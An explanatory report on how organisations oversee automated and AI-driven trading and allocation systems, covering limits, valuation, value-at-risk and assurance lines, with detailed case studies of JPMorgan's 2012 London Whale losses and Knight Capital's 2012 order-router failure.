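# How organisations oversee the AI systems that trade and allocate resources for them

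## Who watches an automated trading or allocation system

An automated trading or allocation system is software that turns data into decisions about money, such as which shares to buy, how much currency to sell, which bank gets the spare cash, or how much of a budget to spend today. Banks and funds have relied on such systems for decades, and ordinary companies use them too. The deploying organisation is the firm that uses the system and bears its gains and losses, whether it wrote the software or bought it. Its directors answer for the results, although most of them will never see the system run. They see only the last in a chain of records that other people keep and check, and oversight inside a firm consists largely of maintaining that chain. Firms developed many of these practices in response to losses caused by human traders and non-AI software.

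### One trade, followed to the boardroom

An invented firm uses a system to trade the shares of a single company. The system reads the latest prices and volumes, forecasts a small rise and produces an order to buy 10,000 shares at no more than £20.10 each. Before the order leaves the firm, a pre-trade control, which is an automatic check that can block the order, compares it with a limit. A limit is a ceiling that someone other than the trader or the trading system has set on a position, exposure or loss. Here the limit is 15,000 shares, so the order goes to the exchange and the firm buys at £20.00.

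The firm now has a position, which is what it holds or owes in an asset or contract at a given moment. In this case it holds 10,000 shares, for which it paid £200,000. Exposure is how much the firm gains or loses when a price moves. Exposure is easy to calculate for plain shares, since the firm loses £10,000 for every £1 the price falls. With derivatives, exposure can differ greatly from the amount paid. A two-week option on the same 10,000 shares might cost about £5,000 but, at first, gain or lose value like £100,000 of stock.

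At the close the shares trade at £19.70. That price becomes the mark, the value the firm records for a position it has not yet sold. The holding is now worth £197,000, and the firm records a loss of £3,000 for the day. The mark for a listed share is hard to dispute. But when a bond has not traded all week and dealers quote anything from 95 to 97, somebody has to choose the mark, and on £1 million of face value that choice can change reported profit by up to £20,000.

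The next figure is value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a model estimates the firm will stay within over a set period with a stated probability. Suppose the share price has a daily standard deviation of 2% and the model assumes a bell curve. The one-day VaR at 95% is then 1.645 × 2% × £197,000, or about £6,500, so the loss should be smaller than that on roughly 19 days out of 20. VaR doesn't measure how large the loss could be on the other day. It also depends heavily on the standard deviation used, and changing 2% to 1% in the model would halve VaR even if the firm held the same shares.

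Reconciliation compares the firm's own list of positions with those of its banks, brokers, exchanges and custodians (the institutions that hold securities on its behalf). If the firm's books show 10,000 shares and the custodian's show 9,000, staff have to explain the difference, worth £19,700, before the firm can rely on its profit figure. In model validation, people who did not build the model check whether it is fit for its job. For example, losses should exceed a sound 95% VaR on 12 or 13 of 250 trading days. If they exceed it on 30, the model understates the risk. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private standards body led by market firms, has proposed in *AI in Trading* (2026) that validators of AI models should at least be able to reproduce a model's outputs under the same conditions.

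Monday's trade reaches the board as part of one line in the board papers: equity strategy, value £197,000, result −£3,000, VaR £6,500 against a limit of £10,000, no breaches. This is management information, the regular reports that senior managers and directors rely on. In a real firm, the line would cover thousands of trades. It has to omit the forecast, the order and the reason for it, because no director can read every order. The board's oversight therefore depends a good deal on who chose what to leave out.

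An allocation system produces the same kinds of records as a trading system. If a program spreads £5 million of spare cash over four banks, each deposit is a position, the exposure includes what the firm would lose if one of the banks failed, and the limit might be £2 million per bank.

### The people along the chain

A trading desk, or in an ordinary company the treasurer, runs the system, watches it during the day and has to stop it when it goes wrong. Where an AI agent quotes prices to the market, the FMSB wants the firm to record both an owner of the code and a business owner who oversees how the firm uses the agent and what it risks. Risk staff set detailed limits within what the board allows, and question the models and the values assigned to positions. Compliance staff do the same for laws and the firm's own rules. Senior managers decide how much money the system may handle and what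 happens after a breach. The board decides how much risk the firm should take. It also hires and fires the head of internal audit, whose staff test whether everyone else is doing their jobs.

This division is usually described using the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line is the managers who run an activity and own its risks. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who advise, monitor and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which gives independent assurance and answers to the board. *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a history of the model by the software vendor Protecht, traces it to a 2003 paper in which Britain's financial regulator noted that many firms already spoke of "three lines of defence". The IIA adopted the model in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. On 8 July 2026 it issued a new text, which the IIA's *Statements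 of Position* (2026) presents as guidance chiefly for boards. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) notes that the core structure is the same.

The IIA's 2020 version acknowledges that second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their challenge forms part of management's own decisions. Auditors are independent because they stay out of those decisions, so an auditor who helped set the 15,000-share limit cannot then vouch for it. A footnote in the same text counts back-office work as first line, which puts the clerk who reconciles the 10,000 shares in the same line as the trader who bought them. The firm therefore has to create any separation between the two itself, for example by giving them different managers and system passwords. This may be why the FMSB's *3 Lines Model* (2023) recommends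 using the model as a lens for examining a firm's arrangements rather than as an end in itself.

### Where the information gets lost

Suppose the message confirming Monday's purchase never reaches the firm's books. The books show no shares, so the program, which has a target of 10,000, buys them again. The pre-trade control uses the same books and allows the order. The firm now owns 20,000 shares against a limit of 15,000, but its records show 10,000, and the reported VaR is half of what it should be. Reconciliation with the broker will expose the gap, but if the firm reconciles overnight, its records will be wrong all day.

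A wrong entry can be harder to find than a missing one. Reconciliation with the custodian's records catches a clerk's error of 1,000 for 10,000, but it may not catch a trading desk that values an untraded bond at 97 when 95 is closer to its true value. The quantity still matches, and the custodian may have no better price. Someone outside the desk has to get independent quotes.

A model can be poor even when every quantity and price is right. A VaR model that wrongly assumes 1% volatility will still reconcile perfectly. Only validation will catch the error, and only if the validators have the data and skill to find it and the standing to refuse approval. According to the FMSB, AI makes this harder because people who understand the models are scarce and it may be impossible to trace an output back to particular inputs. It recommends monitoring outputs closely rather than relying on explanations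 of a model's internal workings.

Senior managers sometimes don't hear of a limit breach even though a risk analyst has seen it. For example, an analyst sees on Wednesday that VaR is £12,000 against the £10,000 limit, the desk promises to be back under by Friday, and nobody tells senior management. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) warns that risks to the whole firm are harder to detect when each function keeps its information to itself. It cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, in which 60% of organisations had not started joining up their assurance work or were at an early stage, and 9% had a mature effort. The survey figures don't measure how often breaches go unreported to senior managers.

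Last, a figure can reach the directors without informing them. They can easily miss a breach reported on page 61 of an 80-page pack under an unexplained abbreviation. A combined profit of £2,000 can obscure a £40,000 gain on one strategy and a £38,000 loss on another. By the FMSB's reasonable test, those accountable should get information "sufficient to support oversight and timely action". Timeliness is the more demanding requirement, since a monthly report can be clear but three weeks late.

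### How much of the trading is AI

Everything so far applies no matter what produced Monday's forecast, but the records the firm must keep to explain the trade afterwards depend on the kind of software.

A fixed rule might be to buy when the 20-day average price rises above the 100-day average. Anyone in the second line can read the rule, work out on paper what it would have done on Monday, and know that it will do the same with the same prices next year. A model that the firm retrains on new data has no such rule to read. Retraining changes the numbers inside the model but not its code, so the same prices could lead it to buy before a weekend's retraining and sell after it. Unless the firm logs which version was live and when, nobody can reconstruct how the model arrived at a particular order.

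An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a sequence of actions with tools. An agent told to keep a share portfolio within a risk budget might read the news, look up the position, sell some stock and buy an option as a hedge, in an order that no programmer specified in advance. The log therefore has to cover the agent's instructions, its permissions and every step it took. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) sorts financial automation into three generations, and distinguishes them more by how much of the work the software covers than by how sophisticated the model is. That emphasis seems right for an overseer, because at each step the software takes over, a person used to leave a note, an email or at least a memory.

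In February 2026 the FMSB reported that AI in trading mostly sits in small modules of larger systems, under human supervision. Most often it supplies an input, such as a forecast of price or volume, to an ordinary execution program. The report's fullest example is a currency dealer that streams buying and selling prices to clients. The dealer's system takes in market data, the dealer's own positions and the news, which a large language model condenses into a signal. A second layer of models predicts prices, measures the dealer's risk and estimates the cost of trading. Pricing and execution algorithms then place orders and adjust quotes using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward. Finally, limits on position, size and price, which sit outside the AI, can block anything it produces.

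The FMSB's case that existing controls can cope relies heavily on that final step, which some descriptions of AI agents remove. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an agentic trading system that would maintain its risk controls autonomously while pursuing goals set by human managers. The FMSB accepts that its assessment would change if firms put AI inside the control layer, but reports that none is doing so in wholesale markets.

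The FMSB's evidence comes from conversations with practitioners at member firms, which have an interest in hearing that present controls suffice, and it includes no count of systems. The main later check is the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Among the 105 that answered the survey in full, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had given agents broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting deployments still at the planning stage. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), which gives the figure of 105, cautions that the results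 describe the firms that took part, not the sector. The figures on agents also do not cover the smaller modules of larger trading systems, such as price forecasts and liquidity metrics, where the FMSB finds AI is used most often.

With those reservations, the February picture still held for institutions in November. St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders at large firms cited the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. The survey also supports their view, though traders have an interest in holding it. In April the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had also judged that agentic AI did not yet present a systemic risk, as quoted in the CNA commentary *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*.

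Private investors have moved faster. The broker Moomoo opened its platform to trading by AI agents in April 2026, and its US chief executive, Neil McDonald, estimated that agents could execute some 20% of its volume by the end of the year, according to the Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*. He was forecasting the use of a service his company sells. Agents on such platforms already place real orders for people who have no risk department, and a small company could easily be in the same position if its finance director opened a similar account.

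## JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, 2012: a new risk model and a loss of over $6 billion

JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion in 2012 on a single portfolio of credit derivatives, in what became known as the "London Whale" affair. At the time, the bank had a large risk department, limits, a value-at-risk (VaR) model, model validators, a team that checked prices and an internal audit function. Human traders in London made the trades, and AI played no part. Only the measurement of risk was automated, and even that depended heavily on manual work. Much of the detail comes from the *Final Notice* (2013) in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the bank £137.6 million.

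### A hedge that tripled in size

The Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. Most of its portfolios did well when credit markets did well, so in May 2006 it approved a new one, the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, meant to offset some of that exposure. The portfolio traded credit default swaps, which work much like insurance. The buyer pays a premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if a named company goes bankrupt. The traders dealt mostly in indices, each of which bundles many such contracts. The index that mattered most in 2012, IG9, began in 2007 with 125 North American companies that had good credit. The portfolio traded the ten-year version of IG9.

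The portfolio made money for several years. It lost about $400 million in the first half of 2009, but the traders kept to their strategy and the portfolio recovered. In 2011 it earned $400 million from the bankruptcy of American Airlines alone. By December 2011 it had brought in about $2 billion of gross revenue, and its notional size, the amount of debt its contracts covered, was $51 billion. That amount is normally far more than the holder stands to lose.

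Management then wanted to reduce the office's risk-weighted assets, a total that gives riskier assets more weight and determines how much capital a bank must hold. The simple way was to close positions, but the office's senior managers learned that a $10 billion reduction would mean closing 35% of the portfolio, which would cost $516 million in trading and forgo another $133 million in expected premiums.

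On 26 January 2012 the portfolio's managers proposed a different plan. The traders believed they had already lost about $100 million that month and might lose $300 million more. Under the plan, they would buy protection on riskier companies. Senior managers had demanded this protection after the bankruptcy of Eastman Kodak cost the portfolio $50 million. To pay for it, the traders would sell protection on safer companies, chiefly through IG9. Protection on a safe company earns the seller only a small premium, so they had to sell a great deal of it. They added $20 billion to their IG9 position by the end of January, while warning their managers that the notional amounts were becoming "scary". The plan was meant to reduce one measure of risk, but it made the portfolio much larger. By 30 March its notional size was $157 billion, about three times its size in December.

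### The new value-at-risk model

The office's senior managers had decided in mid-2011 that the existing VaR model overstated the portfolio's risk and approved work on a replacement. They may have been right. But the traders had also worked out that the new VaR calculation would reduce risk-weighted assets by $1 billion, so the people who wanted the change stood to gain from a lower figure.

On 10 January 2012 routine reports showed senior managers in the office and at the top of the bank that VaR was close to its limits. The office's VaR was $88 million against a limit of $95 million, and the whole bank's was at 98% of its $125 million limit. Trades in the credit portfolio since 19 December accounted for the increase in the office's VaR. By 16 January the office had exceeded its limit and helped push the whole bank over the bank-wide limit. The office's senior managers did not ask for an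 immediate cut in positions.

A week later the bank's senior management approved a temporary increase of $15 million in the bank-wide limit, to $140 million, on the grounds that offsetting trades and the new model would soon bring VaR down. The office also had a temporary limit of $110 million, and it exceeded that too on 25 January, when its VaR was $111 million. Its senior managers heard that the new model would take over from 30 January and that "limit issues should therefore cease beginning from Monday".

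The new model reduced the figure to $66 million, more than 40% below the previous day's. Nobody lowered the limit to match, although the office's managers considered doing so in February and March. Even against the original limit of $95 million, the traders now had $29 million of room. The limit had in effect loosened by more than that, because the office had expected the portfolio's VaR to be 44% lower under the new model. On that basis, $95 million under the new model was equivalent to about $170 million under the old one.

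JPMorgan had independent model validation, which current model-risk guidance also expects, but the portfolio's managers tried to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation" to get quick approval. JPMorgan's own task force, which reported in January 2013, concluded that the reviewers may have hurried and been more willing to overlook flaws as a result, and the FCA agreed. The FCA also found too little back testing, which means comparing a model's VaR figures with the profits and losses that followed.

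The best-known flaw was an arithmetic error in a spreadsheet. According to the task force's report, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the difference between a new credit rate and the old one by their average, but it divided by their sum instead. If a rate rises from 4 to 6, for example, the difference is 2 and the average is 5, so the correct result is 40%. Dividing by the sum, 10, gives 20%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the error halves every measured movement. This halves the volatility that goes into the model, and VaR falls in proportion.

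The FCA confirms that a calculation error halved the new model's overall output, but says the bank could not establish how often the error occurred. The correct figure was $132 million, above even the office's temporary limit, if the error affected all of the $66 million, but lower if the error was intermittent.

Back testing would probably have exposed a persistent error. If daily results follow a bell curve, losses exceed half of a 95% VaR on about one day in five, or about 12 times in 60 trading days instead of the expected three. So the harm from the spreadsheet is hard to measure, but the decision to leave the limit unchanged is easier to judge, because when a new model reports a lower number for the same positions, the same limit allows more risk, however good the model is.

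### The warnings that remained

Besides VaR, the portfolio had a limit on CS01, an estimate of how much it would gain or lose if credit spreads, the price of protection, moved by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). The portfolio broke its $5 million limit on 6 January. By 7 February the excess was more than three times the limit, and by 30 March more than nine times. A senior manager in the office who learned of the breach on 13 February replied that they "had no memory of this limit" and called it old and outdated. The breach lasted until the bank replaced the limit in May.

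The manager's complaint had some merit, because a single figure for the effect of a small move in all spreads can mislead when a portfolio has bought protection on some companies and sold it on others. But JPMorgan's investment bank, a separate division that traded similar contracts, already had a more useful way to analyse the same data, and the Chief Investment Office did nothing to adopt it.

A third measure estimated what the office could lose over a year of severe market stress. On 18 January the estimate was $3.15 billion. A technical problem then stopped the calculation for five weeks, during which the traders kept adding positions. The next estimate, for 22 February, was $6.3 billion. The office's risk staff wrote that a $6 billion loss would be "very difficult for us to imagine" and told the traders that the numbers "look like garbage", but they also asked the group responsible for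 the models about the figures. That group replied that $33 billion of additional notional positions fully explained the increase in the capital measure. The FCA saw no evidence that anyone considered shrinking the portfolio in response.

The loss eventually reached $6.2 billion. It came close to the estimate partly by luck, because the estimate was for a year of severe stress and was not a forecast. But the estimate had doubled for a real reason, which the modelling group had explained in writing.

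JPMorgan's senior management told the FCA that the bank generally set limits low on purpose, so that a breach would start a discussion. This is reasonable if the discussion happens, but the FCA found no sign that it was routine for this portfolio. The office's managers and risk staff tended to distrust the VaR figure or the method behind it, and when VaR went over the limit, they approved a higher limit without finding out what had caused the breach.

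### How the traders hid losses in the marks

The daily profit figure should have made up for some of this, since it would show losses regardless of the VaR estimate. But the bank calculated that figure from marks the traders chose.

Dealers quote a lower price at which they will buy and a higher one at which they will sell. American accounting rules require firms to value a position at the price within that range that best represents fair value, and the midpoint is a common choice. Since 2007 the portfolio's managers had told traders to estimate the value themselves and not to take the midpoint automatically, which the managers likened to "pressing F9 like a monkey". JPMorgan gave the traders no training or written policy on valuing positions. In February 2012, as losses grew, the traders began to choose prices towards the favourable end of the range.

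On 29 February the market price of IG9 was 114.22 basis points, according to Bloomberg, but the traders marked their position at 112.5. Because they had sold protection, each basis point by which the price was lower improved their result by $37.3 million. The difference of 1.72 basis points therefore made the portfolio look about $64 million better. On the same day the traders sold about $7.2 billion of protection on the index, roughly three times the market's average daily volume. The FCA concluded that one purpose of part of this trading was to "limit the damage", since heavy selling could bring the market price closer to the traders' mark. It treated that as a failure to observe proper standards of market conduct.

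In March the managers went further and told the traders to record only losses that a particular market event could explain. The traders therefore left out unexplained losses, which are the ones that most need investigation in profit attribution. They kept a private spreadsheet of the difference between their marks and estimated midpoints, which was $203 million on 12 March and $498 million on 16 March. One trader had come to believe that the $498 million was a real loss they should report, but they reported a loss of only $4 million that day.

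At the end of March, the portfolio's managers had a trader stay late to look for better prices in New York. The office's senior managers were told of a $583 million loss so far that year, a figure that left out hundreds of millions more. In April, the portfolio's managers gave the traders a profit or loss figure and adjusted prices with them until the total matched.

This became much harder after 6 April, when the *Wall Street Journal* described the size of the IG9 position and the market moved against it. On 10 April, the next trading day in London, the traders expected to have lost $600–700 million but first reported a loss of $5 million. A senior risk officer who did not know about the $5 million figure told the portfolio's managers to use market prices, and they raised the reported loss to about $400 million.

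### The people who checked the prices

The valuation control group was meant to catch this by comparing the traders' marks with independent prices at each month-end. It had two members, one of whom covered every portfolio outside Asia. He was a former trader with no formal training in valuation control, and he had written the office's procedures himself. He had to copy the portfolio's positions into a spreadsheet row by row. Between December and March, management heard several times that the group needed more people, but the group received no money to hire them.

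The traders could also influence him. When they disagreed with an independent price, they could send him quotes from brokers, and he could replace the independent price with one of those quotes. At the end of February, he relied on such quotes to reduce the difference between his prices and the traders' marks from at least $31 million to $11 million.

The group also used thresholds that were too wide. A threshold is how far a mark may differ from the independent price before the group corrects it. If dealers quote 99 and 101, a threshold of 1 on either side of the midpoint, 100, keeps marks within the quoted range. The group often used the full width of the range, 2, which would allow a mark of 102, above any dealer's quote. Internal audit later calculated that the threshold for ten-year IG9 should have been 0.75, but the group had used 4.00. In March the group corrected the portfolio's value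 by $17 million, while internal audit put the proper correction at $307 million.

The regulator had raised some of these weaknesses years earlier, though not the thresholds. In August 2008, after mismarking at other firms, the FCA's predecessor wrote to JPMorgan's chief executive with a list of causes to address. They included price checkers who lacked the skill or seniority to challenge traders, and manual processes that left no time to investigate. In 2010 it also noted the bank's heavy reliance on spreadsheets in valuation. JPMorgan began a programme to make valuation methods consistent between its divisions, but never completed it for credit derivatives.

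Internal audit did find part of the problem in time. It reported on 30 March 2012 that the thresholds had no formal documentation and that the group applied them inconsistently, and the bank's senior management received a summary of the main findings. The criticism was accurate and concerned the right control. But the report described the process as needing improvement, and a reader could easily miss that the process was failing to detect losses of several hundred million dollars.

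### What senior managers and directors knew, and when

The bank's senior management knew about VaR from 10 January and agreed to raise the limit on 23 January. The managers one level down, who ran the Chief Investment Office in New York, knew more but also lacked some information. In March they attended a two-hour meeting on capital at which nobody mentioned that the figures left out recent trades. When they found out, around 23 March, they ordered the traders to stop trading.

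After the newspaper article of 6 April, the bank's senior management asked for analyses of the portfolio. One gave an 80% chance that the second-quarter result would fall between a loss of $250 million and a profit of $350 million. Relying on such figures, senior management dismissed the press attention as a tempest in a teapot shortly before the bank's earnings call on 13 April. Between 23 and 30 April alone, the portfolio lost almost $800 million.

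By then counterparties were also disputing the office's valuations. The two sides of a derivatives contract often exchange collateral in amounts that depend on the contract's value, so they have to compare valuations. On 20 April JPMorgan had 14 open disputes in which the office had valued its positions more favourably than the other side. One counterparty pointed out that its prices were close to those of JPMorgan's own investment bank and that it disagreed only with the Chief Investment Office. In March the portfolio's managers had already warned that settling some trades with the investment bank would cost about $350 million. If two divisions on opposite sides of the same trades disagree by that much, at least one of them has the wrong price. The office's senior managers attributed the warning to the traders' paranoia about the investment bank.

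In late April the bank's senior management ordered several reviews before the quarterly report due on 10 May. The reviewers produced different estimates of how far the traders' marks exceeded a more neutral valuation, partly because they used different methods.

| Who made the comparison | Difference from the traders' marks | What happened to the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Investment bank's valuation group | $767 million | Senior management received it on 28 April |
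| Internal audit | $568 million | Internal audit did not escalate its detailed results to senior management |
| The office's valuation control group | $275 million, then $512 million | The corporate controller's office relied on it |

The third figure changed on 9 May, the day before the filing, when somebody noticed that some spreadsheet cells had a plus sign instead of a minus. The controller's office, which had to decide whether the valuation met accounting rules, considered the correction and decided that no further work was needed. It had accepted many of the traders' explanations. Its reviewers and a member of senior management had also asked the portfolio's managers whether the marks leaned towards the most favourable prices, and had received a reassuring answer.

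Compliance staff in London had better evidence, a recorded call between the traders and their managers that later turned out to be about hiding losses. They had already listened to it, but thought it was about how to communicate losses that the bank had already recorded. Nobody told them that a valuation review was under way, so they had no reason to listen again. The FCA blamed "silos", in which people knew too little about each other's work to recognise what senior management needed to hear.

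On 10 May JPMorgan filed its report and disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order, the bank also stated that its disclosure controls were effective. The board's audit committee, which oversees the accounts for shareholders, lacked the information to question this statement. Senior management had not given it the details of the investment bank's comparison or internal audit's review. The committee also did not know that traders had influenced the price checks or that the marks had moved towards the favourable end of the range.

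JPMorgan later admitted much of this. *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (SEC, 2013) includes admissions that senior managers had personally rewritten the office's valuation policies before the filing, and that some executives had expressed reservations about signing the internal statements that supported the chief executive's certification. Senior management had failed to update the audit committee adequately on these matters. The SEC said in a separate statement that the committee was "in the dark" about the extent of the problems.

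The rest of the board was little better informed. The Federal Reserve's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. to pay $200 million* (2013) cites the bank's failure to properly inform its directors of weaknesses in risk management that managers had already identified. In January 2013 Financial Advisor reported, in its account of the bank's internal reviews, that nobody had escalated the dangers in the credit portfolio. This matters most for the board's risk committee, which could hardly question risks it had not heard about.

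In June the bank interviewed the traders, fully examined the spreadsheet and found further errors, which raised the valuation control group's figure to about $670 million. On 13 July it reduced its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million and announced that the portfolio had lost $5.8 billion in six months.

### JPMorgan's explanation and the regulators' findings

JPMorgan accepted early that it had managed the portfolio badly. Its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), slides dated the day of the restatement, called the office's judgement, execution and escalation poor. The full task force report of January 2013 added that the bank's controls had not kept pace with the growing complexity and risk of the office's activities, and that senior management had done too little to check that the office was well run.

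The bank's account was gentler on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. In a statement quoted by ABF Journal (2013), JPMorgan said he bore ultimate responsibility but "responded forcefully" once he understood how serious the problems were. The board halved his pay for 2012. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, objected that the task force had described its views of Dimon as consistent with the conclusions he had reached himself. The objection is fair, because the task force's members were managers reviewing a company run by their own chief executive.

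The regulators did not dispute that the traders had hidden losses from the office's senior managers, or that the bank's senior management had ordered reviews. They disagreed with the bank's more favourable account of the two weeks before 10 May. By 28 April the bank's senior management had the investment bank's figure of $767 million and knew that the office's thresholds were wide. The FCA found that senior management gave too little weight to inconsistencies in the information it already had, and described flaws that ran from the portfolio up to senior management. It did not say that senior managers knew the marks were false. On this evidence, senior management failed in its judgement and disclosure, although the traders' deception made the judgement harder.

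JPMorgan settled with four regulators in September 2013 for about $920 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2013), which supervises national banks in the United States, imposed the largest penalty, $300 million. It found that the bank's controls had failed to identify and prevent the trading behind the loss. More than a year before the settlement, in late April 2012, new managers had taken over the portfolio, stopped using the traders' estimates and begun marking every position mechanically to a benchmark midpoint.

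## Knight Capital, 2012: 45 minutes of trading that the firm could not identify

On 1 August 2012, less than three months after JPMorgan disclosed its losses, the American broker Knight Capital built up $6.65 billion of unwanted share positions in 45 minutes. JPMorgan's losses had grown over months while people argued about what the positions were worth, but the shares Knight held had public prices that nobody disputed. Senior staff could see a large position growing on a screen, but they could not work out where it came from. No human trader chose these trades, and the software that made them followed fixed rules and used no AI.

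Most of the public detail comes from the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

### Old code in the order router

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares, counting both its customers' trades and its own. Some of this passed through SMARS, an automated router. SMARS received a "parent" order, such as a customer's order to buy 1,000 shares, and sent smaller "child" orders to the places where it could find sellers. Once ten child orders of 100 shares each had been filled, the parent order was complete and SMARS had to stop sending more.

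SMARS still contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg also sent child orders, and a counter of completed shares stopped it when the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's code. Power Peg then had no working way to stop, but Knight did not retest it.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order. A "yes" had once started Power Peg and would now start the new code. This was safe only if Knight removed Power Peg from every server, because a "yes" would still start it wherever it remained.

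SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one server. No second technician checked the work. The group responsible for SMARS had no written procedures for installing code, although other groups at Knight did.

### The morning of 1 August

At about 8:01 a.m. an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff about orders meant for pre-market trading. The emails referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30.

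When customers' orders for the new programme arrived, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's systems recorded the customers' orders as complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

Knight's technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which is often a sensible response when a fault appears straight after a change. Those servers also contained Power Peg, so removing the new code caused more incoming orders to activate it.

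The 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. This averages roughly 19,000 executions per customer order and about 100 shares per execution. Some newspapers, including City AM in *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013), reported four million orders, but the SEC's figure was for executions, and it gave the number of orders only as "millions".

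Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy later. Its own trading had moved the market against it. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up over half the volume. The firm lost more than $460 million on the positions. Its shares fell by three-quarters in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and a group of firms that included its rival Getco rescued it. Knight and Getco merged the following year.

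### Why staff did not recognise the position

The 97 emails named both the router and the faulty function up to an hour and a half before the market opened. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, the people who received them did not usually read such messages, and nobody had the job of acting on them. Even an attentive reader might have ignored "Power Peg disabled", since Power Peg was supposed to be disabled. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the day's events by including the messages in its monitoring. That seems right only if the person monitoring them had known what Power Peg was. The emails might have been more useful after 9:30, when staff were looking for a cause. Anyone who had connected the emails to the problem would have had good reason not to remove the new code.

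The shares went into an internal account called the 33 Account. Knight used it to temporarily hold several kinds of position, including executions that its systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought 50,000, the extra 49,000 went there. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell what had produced the new ones.

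The 33 Account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, which counts both shares owned and shares sold short. Knight had not connected this limit to its router, SMARS, or to any automated control on the firm's total exposure, so SMARS could keep sending orders after the account exceeded the limit.

Senior staff watched positions on a monitoring screen called PMON, which showed trades only after they happened. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so a viewer had to remember that the 33 Account was supposed to stay under $2 million. When volume was high, PMON also fell behind and gave inaccurate reports. Staff noticed the account growing at the opening, but PMON could not show the cause. Knight had also given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

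### What the Market Access Rule required

A broker with a direct connection to an exchange can commit large sums before anyone outside the firm has looked at its orders. The Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) makes the broker responsible for controlling that risk. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the rule, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011, a year before Knight's loss.

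To limit financial risk, the rule requires a broker to block orders before execution if they would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total credit or capital threshold. The broker must also block orders that appear to have the wrong price or size or to duplicate other orders. Further controls must ensure that trading complies with regulations. The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule.

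Knight had no automated threshold for the whole firm. Some trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders that had been sent but not yet filled. One group had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that breached their profit-and-loss limits, but nobody had applied this control to the router.

Knight checked for erroneous orders too early, before they entered the SMARS router. The 212 customer orders were valid, and the error arose inside the router, where Knight did not compare outgoing orders with incoming ones. A price check limited orders to within 9.5% of the best quote, but it did not cover these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened, for the exchange's opening auction.

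The written description left out a market-making desk until July 2012, a year after the rule took effect. In October 2011, that desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and quoted prices from it when trading opened on Monday, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

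Knight's reviews of its controls had a similar weakness. The first mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, which could not reveal a missing control. Staff later disagreed about whether some procedures called for evaluating controls or only confirming that they existed. None of the reviews covered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certification that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The SEC treated this as a violation but accepted that the drafting error was unintentional and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake. The correct wording would have met the legal requirement, but the statement would have relied on the same reviews and been wrong.

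Knight paid a penalty of $12 million, under 3% of its trading loss, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls and how it developed software. The SEC (2013) said this was the first case under the rule. Patel's *SEC Settles Charges against Broker-Dealer Personnel for Violating Market Structure Rules* describes a later case, in which the chief executive of a Utah broker had signed the certification without being familiar with the rule.

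### The rule in 2026

The duties Knight breached were still in force in late 2026. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) restates the requirements for controls, regular review and annual certification. The SEC estimates in the notice that the rule covers about 500 brokers, and that each spends 160 hours of staff time a year and $20,500 a year on hardware and software to comply.

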